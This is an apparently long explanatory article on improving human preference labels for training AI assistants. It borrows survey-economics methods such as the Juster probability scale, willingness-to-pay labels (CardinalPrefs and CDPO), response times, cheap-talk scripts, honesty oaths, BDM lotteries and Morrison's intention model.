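Two earlier trials had shown that the wording of the scale affects people's answers. In one, people rated how firm their plans were, but their answers bunched at the three labelled points and added nothing to an ordinary intentions survey. In the other, people gave their chances of buying, but the scale showed odds only at the midpoint, and too many people chose it. When Juster put odds beside every number, the bunching in the middle disappeared.

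Six months later, the probabilities explained about 18% of the variation between households in car purchases, and the intentions about 9%. Even perfect probabilities would explain far less than 100%, because purchases also depend on chance. Once Juster took the probabilities into account, the intentions explained none of the remaining variation.

Most of the improvement came from the 300 households that had said they didn't intend to buy, which bought 32 cars. In the intentions survey, all 300 had given the same answer. The 180 that gave a zero probability for every period bought 8 cars, a rate of about 4%, while the other 120 bought 24, a rate of 20%. Among households that did intend to buy, the six-month probabilities were little help in predicting which ones would.

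The scale has limits even for consumer goods. The results for household appliances were weaker, and intentions still added some information. The probabilities were also biased. For new and used cars together, they averaged 12%, but 17% of households bought one, even though strikes had reduced the supply of new cars. Parackal (2004), in *A Methodological Investigation of the Juster Scale*, describes the scale as a preferred alternative to intention scales whose accuracy varies. *Are experts better than potential users in predicting the uptake* reports that it tends to predict too many purchases in markets where people switch among several brands. People who use several AI assistants are in such a market, so the scale may overstate how often they will return to any one of them.

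### A probability question for AI responses

A label that says only "A" resembles the answer "no" in the intentions survey, since it covers everything from a near-tie to an overwhelming preference. Asking for chances could separate those cases. For the deposit email, the question might read:

> Imagine you are the tenant and have both drafts in front of you. Taking everything into account, divide ten chances among these outcomes: you send draft A, you send draft B, or you send neither.

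Making the rater divide ten chances among the options avoids a problem that Juster suspected in answers about appliances. A household likely to buy only one of four appliances might have answered 8 in 10 for each. The third option also records when a tenant would delete both drafts, which ordinary labels don't record.

If a rater gives 6 chances in 10 to A, 2 to B and 2 to neither, the odds of A over B are 3 to 1, which gives a score gap of 1.1. An answer of zero would make the gap infinite, so the developer could count it as one chance in a hundred, as Juster's card did. These answers are easy to check. If they are accurate, tenants should send A in about 60% of the cases where raters give it 6 chances in 10.

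The question still has the weakness of the Bradley–Terry model. A rater might be 99% sure of rejecting both the misspelled letter and the dangerous medical advice. To measure importance, the question needs a cost that means the same thing on every prompt, such as time:

> Suppose you had only the response you like less. What are the chances that you would spend ten more minutes to get the other one?

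Most people wouldn't spend ten minutes to remove a spelling mistake they could correct themselves, but many would to avoid a wrong drug dose. Raters can answer the question about spending ten minutes on Juster's probability scale, which shows odds beside every number. No published study appears to have tried either question on AI responses.

### Willingness to pay and the CardinalPrefs dataset

Money also provides a common unit, and Whitfill and Slocum chose it. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgments by five labellers on pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Labellers reported that naming an amount made each judgment take 6–10% longer.

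In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the worse response to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In another pair, with a value of 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was a little more informative. An ordinary dataset would record each pair as one win for the better response.

The amounts are harder to interpret because not all of them are in dollars. Some labellers compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset combines the two kinds of answer. Labellers also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess the usual answer instead of reporting their own. In a separate check, their judgments agreed about 67% of the time.

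### The three experiments

Whitfill and Slocum compared ordinary DPO with a version they call CDPO, which learns from amounts. DPO trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one, while CDPO trains it to make the gap between the two scores equal to the stated amount.

The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers gave a direction and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, CDPO put more weight on the preferred model 90.27% of the time and DPO did so 83.29% of the time. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right in 91.67% and DPO in 33.33%. (Those percentages add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as right when the labeller had no overall preference.)

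This is good evidence that the amounts help predict a labeller's overall choice, but weaker evidence that the amounts are accurate, because the same people supplied both the amounts and the choice. Someone who exaggerates the importance of a medical answer will probably do so both times. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it showed promise, which tends to inflate a result. Directions alone were enough to predict the choice in more than four out of five cases.

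The second experiment used a reward model to simulate human preferences. DPO learned which response the model scored higher, and CDPO learned the exact difference between the scores. CDPO's responses earned about 50% more reward on average than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This shows what CDPO could achieve with perfect measurements of preference strength, which human labellers can't supply.

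The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real CardinalPrefs labels:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
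| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did about as well as DPO overall but better on the pairs that labellers had valued highly. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, was about 50% higher than DPO's, though both models lost more than 94% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures.

They interpret the worse result on style as a sign that CDPO training focused on more important qualities. That is plausible if the stated amounts are accurate. But people may also state low amounts for style because paying for it feels frivolous, then choose the more stylish response when using the assistant. The amounts would then understate how much people value style, the opposite of the distortion in ordinary labels.

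The results also depended heavily on $\beta$, the coefficient that limits how far training moves the assistant. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO ranked the preferred response higher 65.0% of the time and DPO 50.0%. At 0.25, both did so 34.0% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. CDPO scored higher than DPO on the weighted measures at every setting, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

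### Whether the error comparison is fair

Whitfill and Slocum offer more evidence that the direction of a preference doesn't fully capture its intensity. They compared each model's score gaps with amounts from pairs it wasn't trained on, and found that CDPO's average squared error was 55.92% smaller than DPO's. They argue that the two errors would be similar if the Bradley–Terry model already captured intensity.

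The comparison is unfair to DPO, which never saw an amount and so had no reason to produce gaps of the right size. The researchers did rescale the amounts to match the standard deviation from Bradley–Terry models, but that may not be enough. Suppose the DPO gaps and the amounts both average zero, have the same variance $s^2$, and have a correlation of $\rho$. The average squared error is then

$$2s^2(1-\rho)$$

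A model that had learned nothing and predicted a gap of zero for every pair would have an error of $s^2$. That would be half of DPO's error if DPO's correlation with the amounts were zero, and it would be smaller than DPO's error at any correlation below 0.5. CDPO has this kind of advantage because it can learn to make small predictions when it is uncertain.

On these assumptions, a reduction of nearly 56% means that CDPO learned something about the amounts, but we can't tell from it how much more CDPO learned than DPO. A fairer test would multiply all the DPO gaps by the single number that best fits the amounts on a separate set of pairs, and then compare the errors.

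### Whether unpaid amounts will do

The labellers said how much they would pay but never actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing Murphy and colleagues, who found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual values of 1.35. That median partly supports them, although the ratios are severely skewed upwards.

The more promising defence is that the size of the amounts may not matter. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's amounts. If a labeller multiplies every true value $w$ by the same number $m$, the standard deviation grows by the same factor, and

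$$\frac{m\,w}{\text{SD}(m\,w)} = \frac{w}{\text{SD}(w)}$$

The exaggeration cancels completely, whether $m$ is 1.35 or 25, and it can differ from one labeller to the next.

Division cancels a labeller's exaggeration only if they exaggerate the value of every kind of improvement by the same factor. Suppose a better fact is worth $4 to a labeller, a better tone $2 and a longer answer $1. If the labeller triples everything, they say $12, $6 and $3, which are still in the right proportions. If they triple only the value of length, they say $4, $2 and $3. Dividing all three by the same number still leaves length worth more than tone, when it should be worth half as much.

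The division also removes real differences between people. A labeller who depends on the assistant for medical questions may value every improvement ten times as much as a casual user does, but the two count equally after the division. Whether that is desirable depends on whose preferences the developer wants the assistant to serve.

Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014) point out that Murphy and colleagues' meta-analysis compared the levels of real and hypothetical amounts but not their variances. The variances matter here because the method divides by the standard deviation. If unpaid answers are more erratic as well as higher, it will shrink a labeller's real preferences along with the noise. A developer could check this by giving some labellers a budget and making them pay for the better response on a random sample of their own prompts.

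### Response time as a free signal

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. If that holds when they choose between AI responses, a developer could measure the strength of each preference by recording how long the choice takes, without asking any extra questions.

Most of this research uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves randomly but drifts towards the better option. The drift $v$ is the difference in value between A and B. When the total reaches $b$ the person chooses A, and when it reaches $-b$ the person chooses B. The probability of choosing A and the average decision time are

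$$P(A) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad E[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of $2bv$. The second gives the average decision time, which provides the extra information. With $b = 1$, raising $v$ from 2 to 4 changes the probability of choosing A only from 98.2% to 99.97%, which would take hundreds of labels to detect. But the average decision time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times add information to choices when preferences are strong.

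Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to account for disagreement among raters in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer A, with $v = 1$, and 30% strongly prefer B, with $v = -3$. About 62% of the choices will go to A, so a reward model will score A higher. But the average $v$ is $-0.2$, which favours B. Response times can reveal this because the raters who strongly prefer B decide more than twice as fast, on average, as those who mildly prefer A.

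Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times recover the average preference, even when every label comes from a different anonymous person. They assume that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding and that values are comparable between people. They tested the method on simulated data and on choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, not on AI responses.

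Decision time is harder to use with AI responses. Choosing between two sums of money takes seconds, but reading two long responses can take minutes, and the reading time may hide any difference in decision time. Careless raters also click quickly, which would make their preferences look strong. And the time it takes to notice a fault depends little on how serious the fault is. A rater can spot a spelling mistake immediately but might need ten minutes with a reference book to confirm that a dose is wrong.

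### A comparison on real labels

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) tested several of these signals on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 crowdworkers. Four people judged each pair of responses and said whether their preference was slight or clear. The researchers ranked the preferences by strength, using one signal at a time, then trained a reward model to give larger reward gaps to the pairs ranked higher. For response times and stated strength, they ranked each person's preferences separately, because a slow reader's strong preference may take longer than a fast reader's weak one.

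Agreement among the four annotators worked best, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary Bradley–Terry method. Annotators' stated strength of preference raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as explaining their choices, obscured how long they took to decide.

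The result for agreement doesn't show that agreement measures importance. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model picks the better response, so a signal can do well on it by identifying which labels to trust. Agreement is good for that, but it would give the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice about the same weight. It also requires several labels for every pair.

### Checking an instrument before relying on it

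A developer can test any of these instruments the way Juster tested probabilities, by checking whether it distinguishes cases that get the same simpler answer. Suppose raters choose draft A in 1,000 pairs, and tenants shown the same pairs send A in 60% of them. The developer then groups the pairs by the chances the raters stated. If tenants send A in 75% of the pairs where raters were nearly certain and 45% of those where they were unsure, the stated chances add information to the raters' choices. If the rate is 60% in both groups, the question isn't worth asking.

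The share of tenants who send A shows only which draft they prefer, so the developer needs a different outcome for grades and amounts meant to show importance. One possibility is to give users the worse response and record how many will wait a few minutes for the better one.

In the meantime, amounts are probably most useful for comparing kinds of prompt. A single stated amount is noisy, but averages over several hundred medical pairs and several hundred pairs of poems could show roughly how much more the medical answers matter. A developer could collect amounts for a small share of the data and use ordinary labels for the rest. Averaging wouldn't remove exaggeration that labellers share about one kind of prompt, so at least some of the amounts should involve real money or real time.

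## Reducing bias while labels are collected

Economists use several techniques while collecting answers, from a short warning to a real purchase, to bring those answers closer to people's behaviour. Which technique would help with preference labels depends on what is wrong with the labels. In the deposit example, one rater may click A without reading either draft, which is a lack of effort. Another may prefer B but click A because the instructions seem to favour politeness, which is a lack of honesty. A third may read both drafts carefully and pick A sincerely, but would send B if the deposit were their own. Only the third rater shows hypothetical bias, and a bonus for careful work won't remove it.

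### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a script, read before the question, that warns people they are likely to overstate what they would pay. Taylor and Cummings (1999) introduced the technique to valuation research in *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods*. Cummings and Osborne (1996) had already described experiments with such a script in *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods*, a report to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

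Groups of participants, many of them students, voted on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to a good cause. In the real version, everyone had to pay if more than half voted yes, while in the hypothetical version nobody paid. Some groups in the hypothetical version first heard the script, which took about five minutes to read aloud. It gave the results of an earlier study, in which 45% of people voted yes when payment was hypothetical and 27% when it was real. The person reading it also suggested that people forget what else they could do with the money, and asked the group to vote as if they would have to pay.

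| Cause | Yes, hypothetical | Yes, hypothetical with script | Yes, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature reserves in Georgia | 42.6% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| Water-safety guides in Albuquerque | 46.4% | 34.5% | 29.7% |
| Rainforest in Costa Rica | 68.3% | 48.5% | 48.9% |
| Walking and cycling paths in Atlanta | 21.6% | – | 24.5% |

The script brought the hypothetical vote close to the real one for all three causes the researchers tested. But only 33 people heard the rainforest version, so that result has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The researchers also didn't test the script on the Atlanta paths, where people hadn't overstated their support without it. A script that simply talked people out of voting yes would have produced the same three successes, and this one included the experimenter's opinion that "I wouldn't throw my money around".

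Later results are weaker on average. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20%. Crane reports a 41% reduction from Penn and Hu's earlier meta-analysis, but that is a reduction in the gap between stated and real amounts. The two figures are compatible, because if people say $20 and pay $10, closing 41% of the gap lowers the stated amount to $15.90, or by about 20%. Penn and Hu also found that cheap talk works better where the actual bias is larger, which is some evidence that it does more than lower every answer.

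In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined 12 studies that measured the effect of cheap talk and published their scripts. Three found it effective, four had mixed results and five found it ineffective. This count is hard to interpret because, as the review describes them, the three studies that found it effective compared hypothetical answers with and without the script, which shows that answers fell but not that they became more accurate. Also, one of the five that found it ineffective had found no hypothetical bias to remove.

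A preference label is a click on A or B, which contains no amount to lower, so a rater who hears that people overstate their preferences has no reason to click differently. Cheap talk is better suited to questions about amounts or chances. For example, if a calibration sample has shown that people say they would wait ten minutes for a better response more often than they actually wait, a developer could tell raters this.

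A script could also warn raters about a distortion, such as their tendency to choose longer emails than tenants do. The warning would probably change some of their choices, but the labels would then partly record the developer's finding. Correcting for length after collection would use the same finding but keep it separate from the raters' answers.

### Making the answer count

An answer is consequential if the person giving it believes it could affect something they care about. In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2007) argue that economic theory predicts nothing about inconsequential answers, because every answer leaves the person equally well off. If an answer might matter, the person has a reason to consider which one serves them best. In a later commentary, *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, they describe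 their aim as extending the revealed preference approach to some survey answers.

In their theory, any chance above zero that an answer will affect the outcome is enough for people to answer truthfully. Experiments that compared binding choices about public projects with choices that had no direct financial consequences suggest that people can answer truthfully in both cases, as long as they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Crane reports that consequentiality closes 95% of the gap between stated and real amounts, but describes the technique as stressing the importance of honest answers, which doesn't go as far as giving people a stake in the result.

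A stake in the outcome can also give people a reason to mislead. Someone who wants a company to launch a new kettle has a reason to say they will buy it, because they can still decide not to once it is on sale. Raters may likewise misreport their preferences if they know their labels will train an assistant for everyone. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) cites experiments in which annotators who believed they were shaping a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they wanted.

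The safest consequence is therefore one that affects only the person choosing. For example, an assistant could tell a user, "I'll write your next ten emails in the style you pick." As long as the developer keeps that promise, the user has little reason to pick a style they don't want. Hired raters who don't use the assistant lack this incentive because their choice doesn't affect them.

### An honesty oath

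In experiments by Jacquemet and colleagues (2013), participants signed a promise, on their honour, to give honest answers before bidding in a second-price auction. In this type of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid one's true value.

In one set of auctions, the researchers told each participant what winning would be worth, so they could check every bid against that value. Bids were more accurate under oath than in any other version they tried, including those with real money. In another set, participants bid to help protect dolphins. The oath lowered the highest bids and replaced some zero bids with positive ones. This is encouraging, because a technique that only made people cautious would have lowered bids throughout.

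A labelling site could show raters an oath at the start of each shift at almost no cost. The oath should help most with raters who choose what they think the company wants. It can't help with a rater who sincerely prefers the longer email but has never had to send one. Raters who sign the oath every shift may also soon stop taking it seriously.

### Asking how sure people are

In a certainty follow-up, researchers ask people who say they would pay how sure they are, and count unsure yeses as noes. Champ and colleagues (1997) asked people whether they would donate to the removal of roads near the Grand Canyon, and how certain they were on a scale from 1 to 10. When they counted only the people who answered 10 as donors, hypothetical donations matched real ones. Blumenschein and colleagues (2008) made real offers of a diabetes management programme to some patients and hypothetical offers to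 others. Counting only yeses from people who were "definitely sure" removed the hypothetical bias, while cheap talk did not.

Crane reports that certainty follow-ups reduce bias by 99% on average, the largest reduction of the three techniques in the release. That figure may overstate how well they work, because researchers who choose the certainty cut-off after seeing the real payments can make almost any gap disappear, and the same cut-off may not work for the next product. Koford found in *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make* that accounting for certainty cut the amount people said they would pay for higher education to between a quarter and a third of the original. That adjustment would be right only if people had overstated what they would pay three- or fourfold, which is well above the medians in the meta-analyses.

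In a labelling interface, the follow-up could be one question after each click: "Are you sure you would choose this one if you had to use it?" Raters choose between A and B, so an unsure answer can't be changed to a "no", and the developer has to decide how to treat it. Suppose 80 raters pick A, 30 of them unsure, and 20 pick B, 10 of them unsure.

| Treatment of unsure answers | Share for A | Score gap |
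|---|---|---|
| Count them in full | 80% | 1.39 |
| Drop them | 83% | 1.61 |
| Count them as ties | 70% | 0.85 |

Dropping unsure answers increases the overstatement here, because the people who remain agree more. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest grade, which may have widened their score gaps in the same way. Counting unsure answers as ties, with half a vote for each response, is closer to what economists do. This narrows the gap, but the only way to check whether it does so by the right amount is to compare the results with users' choices.

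### Why the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism rewards true values

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery could also give raters a financial reason to state what a better response is really worth to them. Suppose a rater has response B, would pay up to 60 cents to have A instead, and will buy A if a random price between 0 and 100 cents is no higher than the amount they name. For a rater with true value $v$ who names $b$, the average gain over all prices, in cents, is

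$$\frac{1}{100}\int_0^b (v-p)\,dp = \frac{vb - b^2/2}{100}$$

which is highest when $b = v$:

| Amount named (cents) | Average gain (cents) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 16 |
| 60 | 18 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 |

The table also shows that naming an amount that is off by 20 cents costs the rater only 2 cents on average, so a rater who doesn't want to think about it has little reason to be precise. A wider range of prices makes the penalty even smaller, so the developer should keep the range close to what people might plausibly pay.

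### Choices that may become real

Many people find it easier to choose between products than to say how much they would pay for one. Conjoint analysis, the market research version of choice experiments, estimates how much people value each feature of a product from their choices, which are usually hypothetical.

Ding (2007) added consequences to participants' choices. The researcher uses a participant's choices to estimate what they would pay for a particular product, then draws a random price and sells them the product if the price is no higher than the estimate. Participants who choose carelessly may have to buy a product they don't want at that price. Ding found that choices made under these rules predicted real purchases better than hypothetical choices did. However, participants have to trust the researcher's estimate because they never see how it is calculated from their choices.

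With AI responses, preferences could be measured in waiting time. A rater who needs a spreadsheet formula might answer several questions, each offering response B now or response A after a different delay. If they choose A with a two-minute wait but B when A would take ten minutes, A's advantage is worth between two and ten minutes to them. One question is then drawn at random, and the rater's answer to it determines which response they get and how long they wait. Raters don't have to estimate an amount of money, and the rule is easy to understand.

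### Giving raters the response they chose

No published study appears to have run a labelling task in which raters receive only the response they chose or paid for. It might work as follows:

1. Each rater brings ten tasks of their own that they need to finish that week, and gets a $5 budget. They keep whatever they don't spend.
2. For each task, the rater compares two responses, picks one and names the most they would pay to get it instead of the other.
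3. At the end, the computer picks one task at random and tosses a coin.
4. On heads, the rater gets the response they picked for free. On tails, the computer draws a price, and the rater either buys the response they picked or gets the other one.

The coin toss gives the rater a reason to pick the better response, in case it lands heads, and to state that response's true extra value, in case it lands tails. A thousand sessions would cost at most $5,000 in budgets, on top of the raters' wages, and would produce 10,000 labels, each with a possible consequence for the rater. But each amount has only a one-in-twenty chance of counting, so an error that would cost the rater 2 cents in an ordinary auction costs a tenth of a cent on average here. Fewer tasks per session would strengthen the incentive but raise the cost per label.

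A harder problem is that raters, unlike shoppers inspecting a kettle, already have the product once they have examined it. Anyone who has read a three-sentence email can type it out again. For long documents and code, the interface could prevent copying and delete the response that the rater didn't get. For short answers, the developer could let raters try two assistants and then sell them a week's access to one. Raters would then make real bids instead of the hypothetical ones that Kirk and colleagues collected, but the bids would measure preferences between assistants, not between individual responses.

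Because raters can also ask another assistant for free, the amounts they name will reflect the trouble a good response saves them, not its full value. A stake also gives people a reason to judge carefully, but not the knowledge to do it. A tenant might say they would pay $3 for an email because it cites a convincing law that doesn't exist, so a rating after the landlord has replied remains useful.

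A developer may not need to attach real consequences to every label. Cummings and Osborne also had participants vote on one cause hypothetically, on the same cause for real, and then on a different cause hypothetically. In the last vote, 28.2% said yes to the nature reserves and 22.4% to the Albuquerque guides, and neither figure differed significantly from the real vote. If labelers respond the same way, a few tasks with real consequences at the start of a shift could improve the ordinary labels that follow.

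### Changing the question or training the rater

Labels may differ from what a developer wants partly because of how raters understand the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied this with a simple computer game in which a vehicle on a grid loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared short stretches of two journeys.

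The researchers wanted to bring people's choices into line with one of two preference models. Under "partial return", people prefer the stretch that earns more points. Under "regret", they prefer the stretch with better decisions, so a vehicle that heads straight for the goal can beat one that collects coins on a detour. They tried three interventions:

- Showing participants the relevant number for each stretch brought their choices closer to both models.
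- Training people to work out the number themselves also did so, with ten people in each group. When people then moved to a different game, only the training in partial return still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.
- Rewording the question had smaller effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the direction of regret.

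In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third model instead moved people significantly towards the regret model. Developers therefore need to test a new wording before relying on it.

Labels that fit a preference model better don't always train a better reward model. The paper concludes that all the training improved what the algorithm learned, but in its results, training people in partial return produced comparatively poor rewards in the original game. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in learning from partial return.

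None of this reduces hypothetical bias, because participants in every group judged somebody else's imaginary journey. It does suggest a simple improvement to labelling, which is to replace "Which response is better?" with a question like "Which draft would you send to your landlord?", so that raters don't have to guess what the label should predict. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments used a game in which the researchers knew the right scores, instead of text.

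### Paying raters for consistency

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how to pay annotators whose effort the company can't see. They assume that an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and picks at random for the rest. Having an expert check the labels works badly, because careful people often disagree about which response is better. On three of the four datasets, a company would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell careful work from careless work reliably.

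They recommend a repeat test instead. Under their assumptions, the chance of the same answer both times is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful annotators who change their minds. With $\delta = 0.1$, an annotator who is careful 90% of the time will repeat about 91% of their answers, and one who is careful 60% of the time will repeat 77%.

The company can then pay a fixed bonus to everyone whose repeat rate is above a threshold, or a bonus that rises steadily with the repeat rate. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of repeated pairs $n$ grows, the loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with the rising bonus, but more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, with the fixed one. Going from 100 repeated pairs to 400 would cut the loss to a quarter with the rising bonus and to about 44% with the fixed one.

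These schemes reward effort only if careless annotators answer at random. An annotator who always clicks the longer response will repeat every answer and collect the full bonus without reading either response. Paying for consistency could therefore make a length distortion worse. The bonuses that CardinalPrefs labellers earned for agreeing with one another carry a similar risk. A developer could guard against this by including pairs in which the longer response is plainly worse.

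### Labels from users who need the answer

ChatGPT users who compare two responses to their own question have more of a stake than hired raters because they want a good answer. But they see both responses whichever one they pick, and some will click at random to dismiss the comparison. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to identify careless users without repeating any comparisons. The developer generates the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other, and tracks how often each user picks the stronger model's response.

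If $\mu$ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins among attentive people, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $\mu = 0.74$, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 would pick it about 27 times in 50.

Cai and Li tested the filter on 400 simulated users who each compared 50 pairs of responses. Keeping the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points in all four of their main comparisons. The filter had no effect when both responses came from the same model, because careless and attentive users then look alike.

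A reward model stood in for attentive users, so the simulation contained no real differences in taste. Real users who prefer the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive. Cai and Li point out that a fully attentive user who favours the stronger model 60% of the time looks the same under the formula as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 who would favour it every time if they paid attention. They address this by assuming a typical value of $\mu$, which works only if users want broadly similar things. The filter addresses users' effort. Any reduction in hypothetical bias comes from asking people about their own questions, and the simulation couldn't measure that reduction.

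### Choosing a technique

A developer with a small budget could begin by naming the criterion in the question and asking raters how sure they are. Both take seconds, and the developer can test them by using them with half of the raters and comparing each half's labels with users' choices. Attaching real consequences to raters' answers costs more, so it makes most sense for a sample of raters, whose labels the developer can use to check whether the cheaper techniques have worked.

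| Technique | Problem it addresses | Extra cost | Evidence | Fit to labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Hypothetical bias | Up to five minutes a session | Many consumer studies, mixed results | Suits amounts and chances, not plain choices |
| Consequences for the person choosing | Hypothetical bias | A promise the developer must keep | Good when people believe it | Good for users, poor for hired raters |
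| Honesty oath | Honesty, perhaps some hypothetical bias | Almost none | Promising auction experiments | Easy to add, may become routine |
| Certainty follow-up | Hypothetical bias | Seconds per label | Strong on average, depends on the cut-off | Good if unsure answers count as ties |
| Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism | Hypothetical bias | Real payments and careful explanation | Sound in theory, weak penalty for small errors | Good for strength of preference on raters' own tasks |
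| Incentive-aligned conjoint | Hypothetical bias | One real outcome per rater | Better predictions of consumer purchases | Good where waiting can serve as the price |
| Naming the criterion in the question | Misunderstanding | Almost none | Indirect, from small experiments with a game | Good for any label |
| Bonus for consistency | Effort | Repeated pairs and bonuses | Mostly theory | Risky if raters can follow a simple rule |
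| Filtered labels from users | Effort, perhaps some hypothetical bias | Low per label | Simulated users only | Good, but may exclude minority tastes |

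## Fitting a correction from stated to actual choices

Better questions and real consequences probably won't make labels match users' choices exactly. A developer can correct the remaining error with a calibration function. The simplest is a list of the purchase rates for each answer, like the one from the kettle survey. But if only a few people chose an answer, its rate is unreliable. The rates also don't explain why only 40% of the people who answered "definitely" bought a kettle, so the manufacturer can't judge whether 40% will hold for toasters. Marketing researchers have therefore modelled how people arrive at a stated intention and what happens to it afterwards.

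### Morrison's model

Much of this work builds on a model that Donald Morrison published in 1979. It starts from a person's true intention, $p$, which is the probability on the day of the survey that they will buy. People report this imprecisely. On a scale from 0 to $n$, the model treats the answer $x$ as the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$:

$$P(x \mid p) = \binom{n}{x}\, p^{x} (1-p)^{n-x}$$

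On a scale from 0 to 10, someone with a true intention of 0.6 will answer 6 more often than any other number, but will answer 8 or higher about 17% of the time.

True intentions also vary from person to person. Morrison assumed that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose height is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and whose mean is $a/(a+b)$. Multiplying the two formulas gives the distribution of true intentions among people who answered $x$, which is proportional to

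$$p^{a+x-1}(1-p)^{b+n-x-1}$$

This is another beta distribution, with $a+x$ in place of $a$ and $b+n-x$ in place of $b$, so the expected true intention is

$$E[p \mid x] = \frac{a+x}{a+b+n}$$

If $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $n = 10$, the average true intention is 0.2. An answer of 8 is then corrected from 0.8 to 9/15, or 0.60, because few people have true intentions near 0.8 and many of those who answer 8 have a lower intention that they overstated by chance.

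Morrison added two more terms. Between the survey and the purchase, a person's circumstances change with probability $c$, and they draw a new true intention from the same beta distribution. Finally, the model subtracts a constant $B$ for systematic bias:

$$P(\text{buys} \mid x) = (1-c)\,\frac{a+x}{a+b+n} + c\,\frac{a}{a+b} - B$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $B = 0.05$, the corrections look like this:

| Answer | Expected true intention | After changed circumstances | After subtracting the bias |
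|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The first two corrections pull every answer towards the average but leave the average itself at 0.2. Only $B$ changes the forecast of total sales. Among people who say they are certain to buy, the share who do can therefore be well below 100% even if nobody exaggerates. Similarly, a developer who finds that raters with 80% confidence in a choice make it only 60% of the time can't conclude from this alone that raters overstate.

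Subtracting a constant is crude. With $B = 0.10$, people who answered 0 would have a purchase probability just below zero, which is impossible.

The model suits the question that asks raters to divide ten chances between two drafts. The drafts are labeled A and B arbitrarily, so the average must be 0.5 and $a$ must equal $b$. If both are 2.5, a rating of 8 chances in 10 for A becomes a corrected probability of 0.70, and the score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.85. A rating of 10 in 10 becomes 0.83, and the gap is 1.61 instead of infinite.

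### Reliability, thresholds and competing rules

Kalwani and Silk (1982) tested Morrison's assumptions in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*. The model implies that if people answer the same question twice, the correlation between their two answers will be

$$\frac{n}{a+b+n}$$

which is 0.67 in the example. In a small study of new product concepts, which used a seven-point scale according to a working paper version, *On the reliability and predictive validity of purchase intention*, people's repeated answers were about as consistent as the model predicts. This is useful for preference labels because the correlation is also the fraction of an answer's distance from the average that survives the first correction. A developer can estimate it by repeating items, before collecting any data on users' choices.

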